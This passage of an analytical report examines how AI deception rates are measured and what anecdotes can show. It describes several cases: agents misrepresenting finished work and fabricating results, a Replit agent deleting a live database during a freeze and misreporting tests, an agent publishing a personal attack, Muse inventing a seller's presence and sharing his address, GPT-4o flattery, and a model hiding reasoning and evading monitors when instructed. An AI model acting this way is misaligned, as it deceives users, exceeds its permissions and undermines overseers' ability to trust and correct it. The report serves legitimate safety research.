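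All of these rates come from one developer. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations also used logs, but it didn't measure deception, so it can't show whether Claude deceives people more or less often than ChatGPT does.

### What the samples leave out

The ChatGPT figures cover only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, use through OpenAI's API, Codex, employees' conversations, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and anyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Most of these exclusions had good privacy or technical reasons, but excluding attachments leaves out any case in which a user uploads a contract for review and the model falsely claims to have read all of it.

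The graders also looked at one reply per conversation. A deception that builds up over many replies may be hard to recognise from the last one. A rate per reply understates how likely a person is to encounter deception over a whole conversation. At 259.1 per 100,000 replies, a ten-reply conversation has about a 2.6% chance of containing a false claim of finished work, if each reply carries the same independent risk.

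OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, graders would find only three or four cases in 700,000 replies, even if they recognised every one.

A monitor might miss kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested this with its coding monitor in April 2026 by removing each kind of misbehaviour from the instructions in turn. Of the cases that the monitor rated 3 with its full instructions, 95% would still have received at least a 2, but fewer than half would still have received a 3. Human reviewers at the time mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so most cases of a new kind could have gone unread.

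### What the graders can and cannot check

A grader that sees only a transcript faces some of the same obstacles as a user. It can compare a claim about a search with the record of the search. It can't visit a restaurant, look inside someone's computer or find out whether a sister-in-law really is a narcissist. Access to the web helps with public facts, though not perfectly. For a separate measurement of factual errors, OpenAI used a grader that could search the web, and it agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. (Where they disagreed, a manual inspection suggested that the grader usually found more of the real errors than the humans did.)

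The fabricated facts category avoids this problem by relying on the reasoning trace. If the trace indicates that a claim is false and the reply presents it as true, the grader doesn't need to research the claim. But OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from conversations led to false positives in this category, and that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 may not have been equally affected. For example, a name might be removed from one part of the record but not another, making the reply seem to contradict the reasoning.

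A more serious problem is that a model might not write down what a grader needs to see. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, though this isn't evidence that it evades them in normal work. Some of Astra's apparent improvement could still come from less revealing reasoning.

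If the monitor caught 84% of Sol's minor misbehaviour but only 59% of Astra's, the measured rate would fall from 19.46% to about 13.6% even if both models misbehaved equally often (ignoring false alarms). To explain the drop in serious cases, the share caught would have to fall by about half. Astra also did better in tests that judged its final message. According to OpenAI, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra in coding tasks selected to elicit dishonesty. So at least some of the improvement is probably real.

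The models may also have behaved differently because the tasks were simulated. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That's reassuring, although excluding those tasks can't account for awareness that the models didn't write down.

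### A developer that measures itself

OpenAI chose the definitions, wrote the grading instructions, used its own models as graders and decided which results to publish. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the conversations are private. The numbers may still be accurate. OpenAI reported that its model invents tool results three times as often as the last one did, which a company trying to flatter itself might not have published.

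The forecasting study also shows how much readers have to take on trust. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions and tests before they looked at the results. They later discovered that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They corrected and disclosed the mistake, which had favoured their method and which no outsider could have caught from the logs. The wrong number would have made fabricated facts appear to more than quadruple in GPT-5.4, when they actually rose by about a fifth.

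### Measuring rates with public conversations

WildChat is a public dataset of about a million conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats. Outsiders can have a current model write a new final reply to each conversation and then grade those replies, without needing private logs or complaints.

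Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this with five OpenAI models on about 100,000 of the conversations. Both work at OpenAI, so they could compare the results with rates from the company's logs. In 95% of cases, the WildChat estimate was within a factor of about 11 of the logged rate. That's far too imprecise to tell whether lying about tools has tripled, but it can separate a behaviour that occurs once in 300 replies from one that occurs once in 30,000. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to the logged one, although the conversations took place long before that model existed.

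Williams and colleagues ran a similar test on three of the models and found an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better in a given category about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An outsider usually can't see the full reasoning trace, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. The average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

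The method is weakest on the behaviours that matter most for deception. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as most relevant to agents: fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty, lying about tools, calculator hacking and claims of background work. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, unless they calculated the two averages differently. Some weakness is to be expected, because many of the sampled conversations give a model few opportunities for behaviours such as lying about its tools. About two-thirds contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting.

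Public conversations also let researchers compare companies, which private logs don't. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any reply it considered misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI model might favour other OpenAI models. A second judge, based on o3, produced almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The ranking is also based on all flagged replies, not just deceptive ones. An independent group could repeat the study with a judge from another company and a definition of deception fixed in advance, but to learn much about agents it would still need newer conversations with more tools and longer tasks.

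## What anecdotes can establish

Public reports are a poor guide to how often AI systems deceive people, but selection bias undermines only some of the conclusions people can draw from them. The agencies that run VAERS warn against calculating rates from its reports but still collect them, because an unusual report can be a good reason to investigate.

A report of AI deception can help show that a behaviour is possible in real use, how it unfolded, how much harm it did and what researchers should test next. Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

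One authenticated case refutes the claim that a system never does something, even if the user posted it because it was shocking or a researcher searched three million posts to find it. Cases selected this way are still real, although they can't be used to estimate how common the behavior is.

However, a wide search calls for stricter authentication. Suppose 1,000 fake screenshots of some behaviour are circulating, and a check exposes 99% of them. Ten fakes will pass, so a determined searcher could find ten "authenticated" examples even if the behaviour has never occurred. Confirmation from someone other than the poster, such as the company or a third party with its own records, is much harder to fake than a screenshot.

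To show that a system made a false statement unprompted, a report needs an authentic record of the conversation, the instructions the system had, and outside evidence that the statement was false. To show that the system lied, the report also needs evidence of what the system represented as true, which usually requires repeated trials.

An account of how an event unfolded needs timestamps and a record of the system's actions, preferably from more than one party. A claim about harm needs evidence of the consequences, such as whether anyone recovered the lost data and how long that took. Choosing what to test next requires the least evidence, since even a doubtful story may be worth testing if it's specific and the test is easy to run.

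### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent running on OpenClaw used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to submit a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the code because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh documented what followed over several instalments in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and the programmer Willison (2026) described the exchange independently.

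The attack was public, so nobody had to take Shambaugh's word that it existed, but it was unclear who had decided to publish it. Shambaugh collected and released data on the account's GitHub activity. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This pattern makes it unlikely that a person was doing the work by hand, but the agent's owner could still have been sending it instructions.

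The owner then came forward anonymously and said they had mostly sent the agent messages of five to ten words, had told it to respond to comments without asking them, and hadn't read the attack before it went up. (Their statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but the denials before and after it suggest they left out a "not".) They released the agent's "soul document", a plain-English file that serves as its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. Nothing in it called for attacks on anyone.

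Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the owner instructed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. These estimates seem reasonable, but they depend partly on the account of an anonymous person with a reason to play down their own role. A nearly identical copy of the soul document had appeared on the agent's blog, but the owner could post there too, so the copy isn't independent corroboration. The only public activity logs cover what the agent did on GitHub.

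The case establishes that someone can set up an agent that publishes a personal attack, and the agent probably did so unasked. It's a poor example of deception because, although the post contained factual errors, there's no evidence that the agent internally represented them as false.

There is less evidence about harm. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and later withdrew the article.

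The soul document is probably the most useful thing to come out of the case, because other people can use it in experiments. A researcher could give an agent the same document, reject its code 1,000 times, and count the attacks. They could also remove the combative lines to see whether the attacks depended on them. The owner had switched between models from several providers, so a researcher would have to test more than one model.

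### The Replit agent that deleted a database

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent part of July 2025 building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, he reported that the agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told him that restoring the data was impossible, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

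The company's response is the strongest corroboration of this anecdote. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this "unacceptable". Replit had a strong reason to dispute the story if it could, so the admission is strong evidence that the deletion happened.

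It's less clear that the agent lied. TechTarget reported that Masad said it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Without them, it could easily have been wrong about the restore function. This explanation is less embarrassing for Replit than a lie would be, but SaaStr's own account lists the same problem. Fortune (2025) also reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options.

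Missing documentation doesn't explain why the agent, according to LatestLY, also invented 4,000 fictional users and gave false test results. The command history might show whether it had seen the real results before misreporting them. According to NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem, which would be the natural place to publish that history. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence, for the same reasons as other chatbot confessions.

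Accounts of the incident also overstated the harm. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed months of work in seconds, and the AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss". But Lemkin got the data back. The remaining loss was about 100 hours of working time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

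The same article explains that Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and live data. An agent working on a test version could therefore delete real records. Replit began separating the databases within days. It could see that the arrangement was dangerous without knowing how often agents deleted data or whether this one had lied.

### The complaints about GPT-4o's flattery

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model had become too eager to please. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

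A single screenshot of ChatGPT praising a bad idea proves very little, but in this case OpenAI's own measurements had been misleading. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well on the company's standard test sets and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the user data looked good.

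An A/B test avoids most of the problems with public reports, since it has a denominator and doesn't depend on who chooses to complain. But OpenAI's test measured whether people liked the replies, and flattery can make people like a reply more. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The complaints pointed to sycophancy, which the company hadn't been measuring.

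OpenAI says it spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, before it concluded something was wrong. So the complaints came before the rollback and probably contributed to it, although OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave them relative to its own data. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

Flattery isn't the same as lying. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* calls the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous", and "disingenuous" suggests that the model didn't mean what it wrote. But neither of the company's posts presents evidence about what the model represented as true. If the model called a mediocre business plan brilliant, it may have learned to rate every user's plan highly, or it may have had no assessment of the plan. It lied only if it represented the plan as mediocre and called it brilliant so that the user would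 believe it was.

Whether the flattery was deception in the broader sense depends on whether users gave a thumbs-up because they believed the praise or just because they enjoyed it, and the rating is the same in both cases. The complaints came from users who had at least partly seen through the flattery, since those who took it at face value had no reason to complain.

### Six questions to ask about a new report

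1. **Is the full transcript available?** An excerpt can leave out a request for role play or a later correction.
2. **What instructions did the system have?** These include the system prompt and anything the user set up earlier, as well as the last message.
3. **Who could check the claim, and did they?** The best evidence comes from someone who looked outside the conversation.
4. **What else could explain the behaviour?** The usual candidates are ignorance, ordinary error, unlucky sampling, imitation of human writing and a hidden prompt.
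5. **How did the case come to light?** A case from a random sample says something about frequency, while a case that someone posted because it was shocking doesn't.
6. **Does the report state a denominator?** Without one, a reader can learn that the behaviour happened but can't learn how often.

Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* recounts a story from autumn 2026 about Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. In this account, a man named Usman offered to buy a second-hand keyboard on Facebook Marketplace from the tech reviewer Matt Robb. Muse accepted the offer and sent the address. Usman took his family to collect the keyboard from Robb's building in Toronto and messaged from outside. Muse replied "Yep I'm here!", but Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit.

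The key message is on record, and the buyer received it himself, so Robb's copy isn't the only evidence. A reader would still want to see the whole exchange, especially how Robb set Muse up. He had allowed it to manage conversations with buyers and had given it his address as the pickup location. He says he never authorised it to accept a lower price, decide when to share the address, or invent his whereabouts. The exact wording of his instructions would show how far Muse went beyond them.

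This false claim was very easy to check because the buyer was standing at the door. If Muse had instead falsely told him that three other people wanted the keyboard, he might have paid more and never found out. Robb also reviews technology for a living, so he was more likely than most sellers to tell the public.

As for other explanations, "Yep I'm here!" is what sellers normally write when a buyer arrives. Muse may have produced it by imitation, without representing Robb as being at home or away. The reply was certainly false, and it gave the buyer a false belief. Whether it was deception depends on what kept such replies going in training, and nothing public shows that it was a lie. (Usman also had no reason to suspect that he was dealing with software, since the messages came from Robb's account in the first person. Meta could change that with a label, whatever the model represents.)

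Muse later apologised. Robb says he then explicitly told it to stop sharing his address and tested it with friends, and it shared the address again. That makes a one-off mix-up over permissions less likely, though it's a test of privacy rather than honesty. On 18 November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported that internal Meta posts described Muse giving users made-up information about purchases. Those were different cases, but they make it more plausible that Muse sometimes invents facts in ordinary use. Nobody has stated how many Marketplace conversations Muse handles, so we can't work out a rate from the story.

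Some reports have no verifiable transcript. In one set of screenshots with more than 14.7 million views, Google's Gemini grew irritable when a user kept asking why KFC was called KFC, and then seemed to threaten to find him when he mentioned ChatGPT. Business Today's *Google Gemini’s KFC conversation takes an awkward turn* found no independent verification, and Google hadn't commented. The outlet asked Gemini, which called the screenshots a staged meme. A chatbot has no special knowledge of a conversation it can't see, and Business Today recognised that Gemini's answer doesn't prove the screenshots were fake.

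### Whether to act before anyone knows the rate

Some people think public reports justify precaution and monitoring even while the rates are unknown. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make this case for monitoring. Shambaugh goes further and wants rules that require AI agents to be identifiable and their owners traceable, and that hold operators liable. He also argues that it hardly matters whether his attacker acted alone, because cheap, untraceable harassment is a threat either way.

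Others think that anecdotes misdirect attention. In the Replit case, the headlines were about an AI that lied, but the most useful fix was to separate two databases. Summerfield and colleagues similarly complain that research on scheming relies too heavily on anecdotes. If policymakers follow the most-shared stories, they may prepare for chatbots that sound jealous and agents that retaliate, and give little attention to false reports of finished work, which are far more common in OpenAI's samples.

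Whether anecdotes are enough to justify a precaution depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose that each deletion an AI covers up costs $100,000, and that the public reports are consistent with any rate from 1 in 100 tasks to 1 in a million. A safeguard that prevents every such deletion for one cent per task pays for itself if the rate is above 1 in 10 million, so it's worth having anywhere in that range. A safeguard that costs $10 per task pays for itself only if the rate is above 1 in 10,000. The reports can't show whether it is, so someone would have to measure the rate.

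Supporters of early action therefore need to show that the reported behaviour is real, that their measure would prevent it, and that the measure's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks even if the behaviour is as rare as is plausible. Separate databases easily meet all three conditions. A rule that every agent must have a traceable owner is harder to judge, because it would burden many harmless users and a determined harasser might evade it. Its value also depends on whether the agent that attacked Shambaugh acted without its owner's instruction. Liability could deter an owner who orders an attack, but if agents attack people unprompted, developers also need to change the models or limit what agents can publish.

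The sceptics need to show that attention to anecdotes displaces something better. The GPT-4o case counts against them, because the complaints led the company to correct a mistake that its own measurements had encouraged. The sceptics also need to say who will measure the rates, since companies hold the logs and mostly choose what to publish.

The anecdote that best supports looking beyond public reports may be one that the public didn't find. 24tv.ua's *ШІ Anthropic надіслав поліції фальшиве повідомлення про вбивство*, a Ukrainian article citing the BBC, describes a message that the Philadelphia police received on 18 July 2026 through a public website about unsolved murders. The sender, an AI agent that Anthropic was testing on randomly chosen websites, claimed to have seen someone who matched a suspect's description. The police system marked the message as spam, so it never reached investigators.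 Anthropic discovered what had happened on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Relying on recipients to complain would have missed this case, but requiring companies to check their agents' activity promptly might have caught it in July.
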